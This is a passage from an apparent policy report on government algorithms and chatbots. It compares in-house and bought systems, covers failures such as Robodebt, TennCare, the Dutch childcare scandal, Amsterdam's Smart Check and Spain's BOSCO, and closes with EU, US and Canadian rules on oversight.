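An "in-house" assistant may still rely on outside companies' technology. Officials in Maricopa County, Arizona, designed a public assistant called Mari, but they built it on IBM's conversational models and mapping tools from the software company Esri. Quinlan (2026), in *Cities are giving their AI chatbots a new dimension*, reports that the county tested 11,000 prompts before the formal launch in June 2026. Mari has about 700 users a month and had received more than 12,000 questions by the end of August. Around 14% were about property tax and nearly 8%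 about adopting pets.

Testing 11,000 prompts is a lot for a service of that size, but the number is of little use without the share of answers that were correct. The county keeps conversations for about 13 months, partly to retrain the system, and only designated staff can read them.

Vancouver also oversees its use of AI internally, through an advisory committee with members from departments such as privacy, legal, equity and Indigenous relations (City of Vancouver, 2025). This oversight covers the city's website chatbot, whose users can fill in a short survey after a chat. The committee includes people who might object to a project, whom MyCity seems to have lacked, but its listed members all represent parts of the city administration.

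### The four arrangements compared

| | New York: MyCity chatbot | Toronto: Quayside | Shenzhen: Futian | Kamloops: staff-built chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it | City hall | Sidewalk Labs, after a public agency invited ideas | District government | The city; staff built it |
| Who owned the system and data | The city ran the site and logged questions; Microsoft supplied the AI service | Never settled; the company proposed an independent data trust | The district runs tools based on a freely available model | Apparently the city, since it may sell the system |
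| Who tested it | City staff, then journalists and auditors | Nobody, because it never ran | The district reported its own results | Presumably city staff |
| What citizens could do | Rate answers, complain or use another channel | Attend consultations, protest or sue | Complain through the 12345 hotline | Complain to the city or vote |
| Who could stop it | The mayor | Either the company or the public agency | District, city or central authorities | The city |
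| What happened | It gave unlawful advice and closed in February 2026 | The company withdrew in May 2020 | The district claimed large gains | Too early to tell |

In three of the four cities, the government that launched the service also decides whether to end it. Citizens influenced the outcome in Toronto while the project was still a proposal, but in New York their influence came later and required an election.

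### Does building in-house align interests better?

MyCity seems to make a good case for building in-house. The city paid the planning contractor, Innovative Business Concepts, $2.5 million, and auditors found no evidence that it had delivered the roadmap, detailed project plans or cost estimates listed in its contracts. The technology office disputed this, saying it had never expected such detailed plans, but agreed that a larger technical team of its own would help the city keep knowledge and rely less on consultants.

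An older project supports the same view. The mayor's anti-poverty office built a benefits website called ACCESS NYC with its own staff in 2006 and relaunched it in 2017. MyCity's benefits page sends people there. Comparing two projects from the same city is fairer than comparing New York with Kamloops, but a website that screens people for benefits is much easier to get right than a chatbot that answers any question.

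Staff who build a system also know more about it. In New York City's public list of algorithmic tools, the child-welfare agency describes the data behind one of its own models in detail, including the number of records used to train it (815,284). For the MyCity chatbot, the city's Office of Technology and Innovation could say only that the training data were "proprietary to the vendor". But a city that builds its own chatbot on a company's language model will also not know what the model was trained on, unless the company publishes the training data. Otherwise, the city would have to train the model itself.

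The claim is weaker for citizens. Officials made several of the decisions that hurt MyCity's users: they kept the chatbot online, widened its scope and chose a flattering way to calculate its accuracy. City employees working for the same mayor would have faced the same pressure to make the chatbot look successful. They might have objected more than a contractor would, but might also have worried about their jobs.

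A child-welfare agency uses a model to choose about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year for an extra quality review. No supplier profits from the model, but the agency's algorithms have still come under scrutiny, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). Whoever wrote the code, a family under investigation may want something very different from what the agency wants. Amsterdam had a similar experience when it tried to develop a fair model for checking welfare applications.

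New York is moving towards building more of its technology itself. In July 2026 it announced five teams of technologists who will work alongside city agencies, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Launches "Public Interest Technology (PIT) Crew"* (2026). The first team will build an online complaint portal for people who struggle to cancel subscriptions. A 2025 law also requires the city to have an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will assess the risks of agencies' tools and handle public complaints. The city missed the June deadline for setting it up. The budget includes $1.4 million for six staff, but City & State found no sign in July that the office existed.

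The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that building a system in-house can help an agency understand and change it, but doesn't give the agency a reason to put citizens first. That requires someone outside the team who can test the system and act on the results, whether the agency built or bought it.

### Why famous failures mislead

These cases are also a biased sample. MyCity became famous because it was a prominent mayor's project in a city full of reporters, and anyone with a web browser could test it. Kamloops made the news because city staff had built something unusual. The comparison is between a notorious failure and a positive news story less than two weeks old.

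An example with invented numbers shows how much selective reporting can distort failure rates. Suppose that 20 cities buy a chatbot and 20 build one, and that four in each group fail. Journalists report all four failures among the bought chatbots but only two of the 16 successes, because they don't consider a bought chatbot that works newsworthy. Among the chatbots built in-house, they report one failure and eight successes, mostly in positive stories about local staff. Readers will see a failure rate of 67% for bought systems and 11% for in-house ones, when the true rate is 20% for both.

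Since 2020 New York's youth department has run a little-known chatbot that gives preset answers about after-school and family programmes. It handles about 2,100 requests a day, Route Fifty reports. The city's MyCity chatbot received only slightly more than that in two months. Microsoft supplies the technology for both. Preset answers can be out of date or unhelpful, but the youth department's chatbot can't produce a made-up law. The decision to let MyCity's chatbot write its own answers may therefore have mattered more than the decision to buy it.

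A fairer study would start from a list of services rather than scandals. New York's agencies reported 86 algorithmic tools for 2025 and named any suppliers involved. Researchers could select those that answer the public's questions, add similar tools from other cities, and ask each one the same few hundred questions. They would also need to compare tools of similar age and difficulty, because a city may build the simple ones itself and buy the hard ones. Even the list would miss some cases, since 39 of the 58 agencies that took part reported no tools, and a city that decided against a chatbot for good reasons has nothing to report.

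## Case reports from welfare and social services

People who live on benefits usually have no other income while they dispute a decision, so a mistake that costs the agency almost nothing can leave them unable to pay the rent. By contrast, a shopkeeper who doubts a city chatbot can look up the law elsewhere.

Agencies also have a reason to tolerate some of these mistakes, whether they bought the system or built it. Governments often set savings or fraud targets for their welfare departments, and a wrongful debt counts towards the target until somebody overturns it.

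### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. It used simple automation, not machine learning. Software compared the yearly pay that employers had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly pay that claimants had reported to the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits. If the figures didn't match, the department told the claimant to go online and explain the difference. If she didn't reply, or couldn't explain it, the software spread her yearly pay evenly over the period of employment and recalculated her benefit for each fortnight.

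Australian law generally bases these benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose a woman is paid 2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing in the next 13. Averaging her yearly pay of 26,000 makes it look as if she earned 1,000 every fortnight.

Suppose also that the benefit is 600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200 (these rules are invented). She claims only after losing her job and correctly receives 600 a fortnight. At an income of 1,000 a fortnight she would have been due 200, so the software calculates an overpayment of 400 in each of 13 fortnights, or 5,200 in total. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to 5,720 even though she owes nothing.

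The example assumes that the employer's record covered the whole year. If the employer had given the correct dates, averaging would have produced 2,000 in each of the 13 working fortnights and no debt. Averaging also works for people with steady pay. It fails for people with irregular work and for students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year, as Peter Whiteford, an expert witness on the scheme, explains in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation).

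The department had used averaging before, but rarely, and usually with the claimant's agreement. Its officers had reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers for information. The new scheme covered 866,857 mismatches over three tax years, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Claimants now had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, though nobody had told them to keep their payslips.

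### Who knew and who objected

In 2022 a new government set up a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). The inquiry found that officials had objected before the scheme began, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that debts based on averaging might not be lawful. In January 2015 another official there strongly advised against the plan.

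Human Services' own analysis in 2014 showed that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts that staff calculated by hand. That figure doesn't measure how large the differences were, but it should have stopped anyone from treating an average as proof of a debt.

Human Services removed the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from the proposal. The version that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The minister for social services, Scott Morrison, had earlier signed a brief stating that the plan needed new legislation. The Royal Commission concluded that he allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why that advice had changed.

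About 60% of the 2,600 people in a pilot that year didn't respond to the department. At full scale, most cases would therefore end in a debt based on averaging. Officials drafted a brief on the results for Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, but a manager stopped it. The Royal Commission thought someone might have told her the results orally instead.

Frontline staff objected too. In 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor and then more senior managers that the process missed information needed to calculate debts. She wrote to Campbell in January 2017, and the Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns.

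By then the scheme was in the news, and officials and critics were arguing about figures that did not measure how often the department was right. The department announced that about 80% of its initial letters had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. But the 80% included any letter that led to a wrong debt.

Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, gave the media information about claimants to distract from criticism and discourage it. The Royal Commission called this an abuse of power. The disclosures also made complaining riskier for people who already had little reason to expect a fair hearing.

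### Why the checks failed

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, began an inquiry into the scheme in early 2017. The Royal Commission found that the departments of Social Services and Human Services both deceived the Ombudsman's office. Social Services had legal concerns about the scheme and falsely claimed that Human Services had adjusted it to deal with them. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it continued for more than two years.

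Some claimants had already won their cases. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the Robodebt scheme continued even though the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected the use of averaging in numerous first-level decisions.

Individual appeals put little pressure on an agency. Suppose 1,000 people are each wrongly told they owe 2,000, and 20 of them appeal and win. The department gives up 40,000 and can still collect 1.96 million from the rest. The appeals would threaten the scheme only if a ruling in one case obliged the department to correct the others. The Royal Commission recommended publishing significant first-level decisions and alerting senior officials to them.

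The scheme stopped using averages as the sole basis for debts after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the process didn't comply with the law. The first internal legal warning had come about five years earlier.

The scheme was also a poor way to save money. So many people needed help that the department had to bring in many temporary staff, and it had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. The harm to people was far worse. Some went without food, and the Royal Commission knew of a number of people who died by suicide after receiving alleged debts.

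### Compensation and penalties

The Australian government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of roughly A$1,960 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. In 2020 it settled a class action for A$112 million.

The Royal Commission later uncovered evidence that hadn't been considered in the first settlement, and lawyers reopened the case. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

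In August, Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the class action's financial backer had appealed over its own share. Parliament also had to exempt the compensation, since a lump sum might otherwise have been taxed or reduced claimants' benefits. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes the planned exemption, and OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that it passed in September.

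Individual officials faced much lighter consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission found that the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

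It didn't refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because criminal courts couldn't use some of their key admissions. An inquiry that can compel people to answer may therefore uncover the truth without being able to punish anyone.

The department's own officials devised Robodebt, so no outside supplier was to blame for the averaging. In 2017 the department hired the consulting firm PwC to review the scheme. PwC prepared a critical report, but the department never received it. After the Royal Commission drew attention to this, PwC promised to repay its A$853,859 fee and parted with a partner who had given evidence. Crikey (2023) calculated that the repayment was about 0.03% of the firm's yearly revenue.

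### Tennessee's Medicaid system

Medicaid is American public health insurance, mainly for people with low incomes. Each state runs its own programme under federal rules. Tennessee's, called TennCare, covers about 1.5 million people and checks who qualifies through a computer system that the consulting firm Deloitte developed and operates.

People can qualify for Medicaid in several ways, so the state has to check the others before it ends someone's coverage. For example, a woman who qualified as the parent of a young child may still qualify because of a disability after the child grows up.

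A federal court ruled in August 2024 that TennCare often failed to do this. According to the Network for Public Health Law, notices were also missing or misleading, and TennCare denied people the chance to contest decisions. These failures compounded one another, because someone who doesn't know why she lost her insurance can't easily show that the reason was wrong.

Judge Waverly Crenshaw found that TennCare had broken Medicaid law, disability law and the US Constitution. He wrote that the agency "sat on its hands for months" before fixing errors that had wrongly ended disabled people's coverage, as Tennessee Lookout's *Federal court* reported. He added that people entitled to care shouldn't need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get it.

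The ruling covers thousands of people. A system of this size can harm that many people and still look accurate. If it handled 99.5% of 1.5 million people correctly, it would mishandle 7,500.

### How responsibility fell between Tennessee and Deloitte

The claimants sued TennCare's director, Stephen Smith, not Deloitte. StateScoop's *Automated Medicaid system contributed to thousands losing health care coverage* reported that the judge considered the computer system partly to blame. The judge still ruled against the state, which must provide Medicaid lawfully no matter who runs its software.

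That division makes sense for some of the failures. Tennessee was responsible for giving people fair hearings, and better software wouldn't have changed a policy of refusing them. Responsibility for the missed routes to coverage is harder to divide. Deloitte might have programmed the rules wrongly, or the state might have given it the wrong rules or failed to pay for a correction. Which of these happened makes little difference to claimants, but it greatly affects what the state could recover from Deloitte under the contract.

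The opinion experiments described earlier found that people held an agency less responsible for an algorithm if an outside firm had developed it. The court's approach gives agencies a better incentive, because an agency that can't pass its legal responsibility to a supplier has a reason to test what it buys and to demand protection in the contract.

The ruling came about four years after the claimants sued in 2020. Grusin and Edwards (2024), in *Case Explainer*, called it a major victory for TennCare's members, although their organisation had helped to bring the case. The ruling didn't restore everyone's insurance at once. Fierce Healthcare's *TennCare violated healthcare rights of Tennessee Medicaid beneficiaries, judge rules* reported that the judge delayed a decision on what the state would have to change while the two sides entered mediation, and that the state could still appeal.

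Deloitte has designed a similar system for Texas, according to TDMR's *Judge Rules Thousands Illegally Booted off Tennessee Medicaid by Deloitte System*. The Texas system may not have the same errors, but officials there could test for the ones found in Tennessee. They could start by counting how many people who have just lost Medicaid eligibility on one basis still qualify on another.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

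The public learned in 2019 that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles and look for fraud in childcare benefits. Over six years, officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Families fell into debt, and some into poverty. The government resigned in 2021.

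The harm in this scandal came from the combination of an algorithm that flagged too many migrants and a system that treated suspected families as frauds. The algorithm would have done limited damage if an official had then examined each case fairly. Correcting the algorithm alone would probably not have been enough.

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) called for compulsory human rights assessments before governments use algorithmic systems, effective oversight while the systems run, and remedies for people they harm. Amsterdam, which was already developing its own welfare algorithm, tried to adopt most of these measures.

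### Smart Check: a fairer way to choose whom to investigate

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced. The investigation may delay her payments.

Caseworkers flagged about 7% of applicants for investigation, and more than half of those investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

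Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, in 2019. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and past benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was trained on about 3,400 past investigations and gave each application a risk score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that shows staff how much each fact adds to the score. The score didn't decide the claim; one employee was supposed to check whether an investigation was justified, a second to investigate, and a third to make the final decision, according to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in a public register.

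Money was a motive for Smart Check too. The city projected that it would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection. The city later estimated the project's cost at about €535,000, so at that rate the model would have paid for itself in under three months. But the team also knew that the city would cancel the project if it couldn't correct any bias, a condition Robodebt's managers didn't face.

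### Four ways to measure bias

Journalists at the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained several versions of the model and had the city run tests on its private data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
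| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants needing no investigation whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who needed no investigation | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the fourth suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because those flagged by the model were more likely to be innocent than flagged non-Dutch applicants.

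As with the Ontario college's predictions, no model could satisfy every measure, because the two groups seemed to need investigating at different rates. The figures in the table imply a rate of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Part of that difference may not have been real, since the city admitted that its investigators' labels were open to subjective interpretation.

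Amsterdam chose the second measure, which spreads the burden of mistaken investigations evenly across groups. This is a reasonable choice for a welfare office because it focuses on harm to applicants, but people who prefer a different measure will always be able to find evidence of unfairness.

### Bias tests and objections from claimants

Before using Smart Check on live cases, the city ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022 and asked experts to review the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for applicants. By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

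The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before replacing a manual process. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave cases with serious errors more weight if the applicant was Western and less if not, and did the opposite for cases without errors. This almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, then fared even worse by comparison.

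The data protection officer, a city privacy commission and Deloitte approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and interest-group representatives, told the city to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate. It also objected to using age as a sign of risk and to the lack of democratic control.

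The city removed age and some other variables but continued the pilot. Its managers treated the council's advice as a list of faults to fix, although the council had objected to the whole idea. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to agree. He may have been right, but its members also knew more than he did about what it is like to be investigated.

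Elected city councillors had even less say beforehand. They learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to launch, after years of development.

### What happened in the pilot

Between April and August 2023, Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real welfare applications through Smart Check. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations, not fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at picking cases that warranted investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens were more likely to be wrongly flagged than people without Dutch citizenship.

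The model led to extra investigations because it overestimated how common problems were. More than half of its training cases had been worth investigating, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. Raising the threshold above 0.56 would have reduced the number of flags.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose that 800 men and 800 women applied, and that the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and about 18% of the women, a rate 22% higher. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap at least that large would appear in about one in 13 such pilots.

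Amsterdam's own account on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, is more positive. It says that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but that the city couldn't determine whether the model discriminated. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two methods on the same applications. A comparison with earlier months could favour either method if the applicants had changed.

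A better pilot would have had caseworkers also screen every application without seeing the score. The city could then have investigated everyone flagged by either method, plus a small random sample of the rest. That would have meant more intrusive checks on innocent people, which the Participation Council objected to.

### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser to the project, recommended ending it. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't rule out discrimination. De Koning had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The city council agreed with the decision in April 2024.

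Groot Wassink later said that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The childcare scandal had given Dutch politicians a strong personal reason to stop such a project early, which makes this one of the clearer cases of an earlier failure changing an agency's incentives.

It is less clear whether claimants benefited. They avoided a system that might have discriminated, but Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, were also biased. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. In 2024 it also abolished the Participation Council, so claimants lost the body that had been the first to object to the system.

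### Spain's BOSCO and the fight over its code

Spain gives poorer households and some other groups a discount on their electricity bills. A program called BOSCO, which belongs to the ministry responsible for energy policy, checks who qualifies. Errors in the program's setup affected thousands of vulnerable people.

Civio, a Spanish transparency group, asked for the source code in 2018 so that outsiders could check it against the law. The government refused, arguing in part that disclosure would breach intellectual property rights. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) dismisses this as an excuse. A ministry has no competitor in deciding who gets a public discount, whereas a private supplier can at least say that a rival might copy its product.

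Civio lost in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court agreed in November 2024 to hear the case. In September 2025, after weighing the competing interests, it ruled for Civio and concluded that the ministry must provide the code (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025).

The code is especially useful here because BOSCO, like Robodebt, follows written rules. Suppose the law gives the discount to anyone on a minimum pension, but the program recognises only retirement pensions. A widow on a survivor's pension would see only a refusal. A programmer who compared the code with the law could find the mistake and identify everyone it might affect.

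The same access would reveal less about a machine-learning system such as Smart Check, whose behaviour depends on what it learned from past cases. Outsiders would also need the trained model and realistic test data. An agency can provide this without handing over private records, as Amsterdam did when it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned totals.

Even for BOSCO, the ruling gave Civio a way to look for errors but no way to compensate the households that had missed out. The judgment came seven years after the request, and in that time anyone the program wrongly refused had to challenge the decision without seeing the program's rules.

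### A system that found more of the people in need

De Zwart suggested a different use for the technology, an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo's government sent emergency cash to poor people by mobile phone, but it had no full register of household incomes to show who needed it most. Researchers trained a machine-learning model on phone records and survey data, and part of the programme used the model's estimates to decide whom to pay in poor rural areas.

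Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, compared a model that used phone data to choose aid recipients in Togo with the options the government had considered for choosing them by where they lived. The model wrongly left out 4% to 21% fewer poor people than those options. It wrongly left out 9% to 35% more than methods based on a full social register would have, but Togo had no such register.

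These comparisons rest on survey data rather than a randomised trial, and a system based on phone records tends to miss people who have no phone. Still, the system was used in practice and had a measured benefit for people who needed help.

The fixed budget may have mattered as much as the model. A government with a fixed sum to give away saves nothing by wrongly refusing someone, because the money goes to somebody else. The agency therefore wants accurate decisions for much the same reason applicants do. Robodebt's budget savings, by contrast, grew with every debt, including the incorrect ones.

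### How the remedies compare

| | Who found the fault | How long correction took | Who paid | Consequences for suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Government lawyers and staff, then claimants and tribunals | About five years from the first legal advice to the end of averaging | Claimants first, then taxpayers | PwC agreed to return a fee for its review |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents and their lawyers, journalists and members of parliament | Accusations continued for six years | Families first, then taxpayers | The government ran the system itself |
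| Tennessee | People who lost cover, through a lawsuit | Four years from lawsuit to ruling | People without insurance, and the state | The ruling was against the state, not Deloitte |
| Smart Check | Claimants' representatives, then the city's own tests | Months from the start of the pilot | The city, about €535,000 | The city built it itself |
| BOSCO | Civio and affected households | Seven years from request to ruling, for the code alone | Households that missed the discount | The ministry owns the software |

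The delays usually came after the fault was known. Australian officials knew about the problem with averaging before Robodebt began, and Tennessee was slow to fix errors that affected its whole system. Smart Check ended fastest because the people running it had agreed beforehand what would count as failure and measured it themselves. They also had much less to lose by admitting the problem, since the city had not yet claimed any savings or accused thousands of people.

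Suppliers faced few consequences in these cases. Officials made the main design choices in Robodebt and Smart Check, so there was little to punish a supplier for. Tennessee is a better test of whether a contractor is held responsible for a faulty system, and there the lawsuit put the legal burden on the state. An agency that wants its supplier to share that burden has to secure this in the contract, because claimants are likely to sue the body that owes them the benefit.

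The Australian case also suggests that a remedy reaches more people if they don't have to ask for it. An agency that can automatically find people to charge them a debt can usually find them again to refund it. The government's refunds went to about 381,000 people, while the later settlement, which pays people who registered, covers about 125,000. The two groups may not have had the same rights to payment, so the gap is only a rough guide.

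## Legal duties, public registers and citizen participation in practice

The court in Tennessee had to decide who was responsible for a faulty benefits system after people had already lost their insurance. A law can instead divide the duties before anyone uses the system, and the European Union's AI Act is the most detailed attempt at this. It calls whoever develops a system the "provider" and whoever uses it the "deployer". In a public service, the provider is usually the supplier and the deployer is usually the agency, though an agency that builds its own system is both.

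The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that assesses whether people qualify for essential public benefits, or that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The supplier of a chatbot that gives out opening hours has much lighter duties, mainly to make sure people know they are talking to a machine.

### One benefits system under the EU rules

Suppose a city buys a machine-learning system that estimates whether applicants qualify for housing benefit. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked, shows what each party would have to do once the high-risk rules apply.

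The supplier has to test the system, manage risks, check the training data, measure accuracy and write technical documents. It then judges for itself whether the system complies. For benefits systems, no outside inspector takes part, although the European Commission can change this. The supplier signs a declaration taking responsibility for compliance and enters the system in an EU database.

The city must check that database, because a public authority may not use a high-risk system that isn't registered there. It then registers its own use and carries out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessment describes how and how often the city will use the system, whom it could harm and in what way, how staff will oversee it, and what the city will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The city sends the results to the national regulator but doesn't have to wait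 for approval. In similar cases it can reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the supplier. The Act's preamble suggests involving the people affected, but the city doesn't have to consult claimants.

Once the system is running, the city must put competent staff in charge of overseeing it, and suspend it if they have reason to think it is dangerous. The city must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, if it controls them. Six months is short for a benefits dispute, since Robodebt went back up to five years. Unless another law requires longer storage, the EU city could delete the logs before an appeal was heard.

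The city also tells the applicant that it uses the system. If the city refuses her claim on the basis of the system's output, and she thinks the refusal harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. She can also complain to the regulator, which must take her complaint into account in its work. But the Act doesn't require the regulator to rule on her claim, so she still needs an ordinary appeal to get the money.

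A national regulator normally supervises both the supplier and the city. Since the 2026 changes, however, the EU's AI Office supervises a supplier that built the system on its own general-purpose AI model. The national regulator still supervises the city, so neither authority sees the whole case unless they cooperate.

The supplier risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). The same maximum applies to the city's duties when it uses the system, but each country decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined. The fine also doesn't cover the duty to assess the effect on people's rights. Countries can add their own penalties, but in a country that doesn't, a city could skip the assessment without paying a fine. The game models described earlier suggest that an agency will often skip checks if it loses nothing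 by doing so.

### The postponed deadline

These high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for benefits systems because neither the technical standards nor the national regulators were ready.

Systems already in use by then get longer to comply. If a public authority's system doesn't change significantly, the authority and its supplier have until 2 August 2030. Agencies and suppliers therefore have a reason to launch early, because a city that launched in November 2027 could run its system for more than two and a half years before the rules applied, while a city that launched a month later would have to comply from the first day.

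Claimants' rights in the meantime are unclear. The regulation postponed the parts of the Act that define high-risk systems and set duties for suppliers and agencies, but not the articles on complaints and explanations. A refused applicant could argue that she has had a right to an explanation since August 2026, and the city could reply that no benefits system counts as high-risk until December 2027. A court will probably have to settle the question.

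The duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot started in August 2026, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms. Data protection law also already restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. In 2023 the EU's top court ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A benefits score that officials almost always follow might count too.

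### Where each party can point to another

The Act gives agency and supplier separate duties, but many failures involve both.

| Failure | What the supplier can argue | What the agency can argue |
|---|---|---|
| Officials approve whatever the system recommends | The agency chose and trained the officials | The supplier designed the oversight, and staff followed its instructions |
| The system makes more mistakes about one local group | The agency's records differ from the data used in testing | The supplier trained the system and declared that it complied |
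| The impact assessment missed a risk | The agency knows its own residents | The supplier's documents didn't mention the risk |
| Nobody can explain a refusal | The duty to explain falls on the agency | Only the supplier knows how the system reached its score |
| Staff use a general chatbot to judge claims | The terms of use ruled this out | The supplier won't hand over the documents needed to check it |

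The first of these is probably the most common. Abbasi and colleagues warn that if a tender doesn't specify how officials will oversee a system, the supplier ends up deciding. The result may be an override button that nobody has time to use. A city can instead specify in the tender which decisions need a person's approval, how staff can suspend the system, and who has the authority to do so.

An agency that uses a general tool for a high-risk purpose becomes its provider under the Act and takes on all the supplier's duties. This is a risk for councils whose staff already paste case notes into ChatGPT. The original company normally has to help by sharing documents and known weaknesses. It is excused if it clearly stated, for example in its terms of use, that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, which can leave a council with duties it cannot perform.

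Another gap is that the Act's preamble excludes programs that only follow rules people wrote. A scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act, and BOSCO might too.

### American, Canadian and Chinese rules

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes a mix of presidential policy, agencies' existing powers, voluntary standards and state laws.

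The most important documents for federal agencies are two memos that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Under the first, which covers use, an agency must test a high-impact system and assess its effects before launching it. After launch, the agency must monitor the system, train staff, give people a way to appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system unless its own chief AI officer grants a waiver. Under the second, which covers purchasing, agencies must prevent suppliers from training commercial AI on non-public government data without consent. They must also protect themselves against lock-in, for example by securing the right to move their data elsewhere. In December 2025 the office added contract terms meant to keep language models truthful and politically neutral.

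Memos bind agencies, but a citizen generally can't sue an agency for breaching one. She would have to sue under the Constitution or benefits law instead, as the claimants in Tennessee did.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire before they use a system to make or support decisions about people. The answers determine the system's impact level, from 1 to 4, and the department publishes the results. Duties get stricter at higher levels, with outside review required from level 2. At levels 3 and 4, a human must make the final decision.

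The department scores its own system. A system that scores 55% of the maximum risk is at level 3. If the department reports at least 80% of the possible safeguards, it can deduct 15% from the risk score. This lowers the system to level 2, where a human no longer has to make the decision. That may be reasonable if the safeguards work, but a few generous answers from the department could be enough to remove a person from the decision. The directive applies to decisions, so it probably doesn't cover a chatbot that only gives information, like the tax agency's Charlie.

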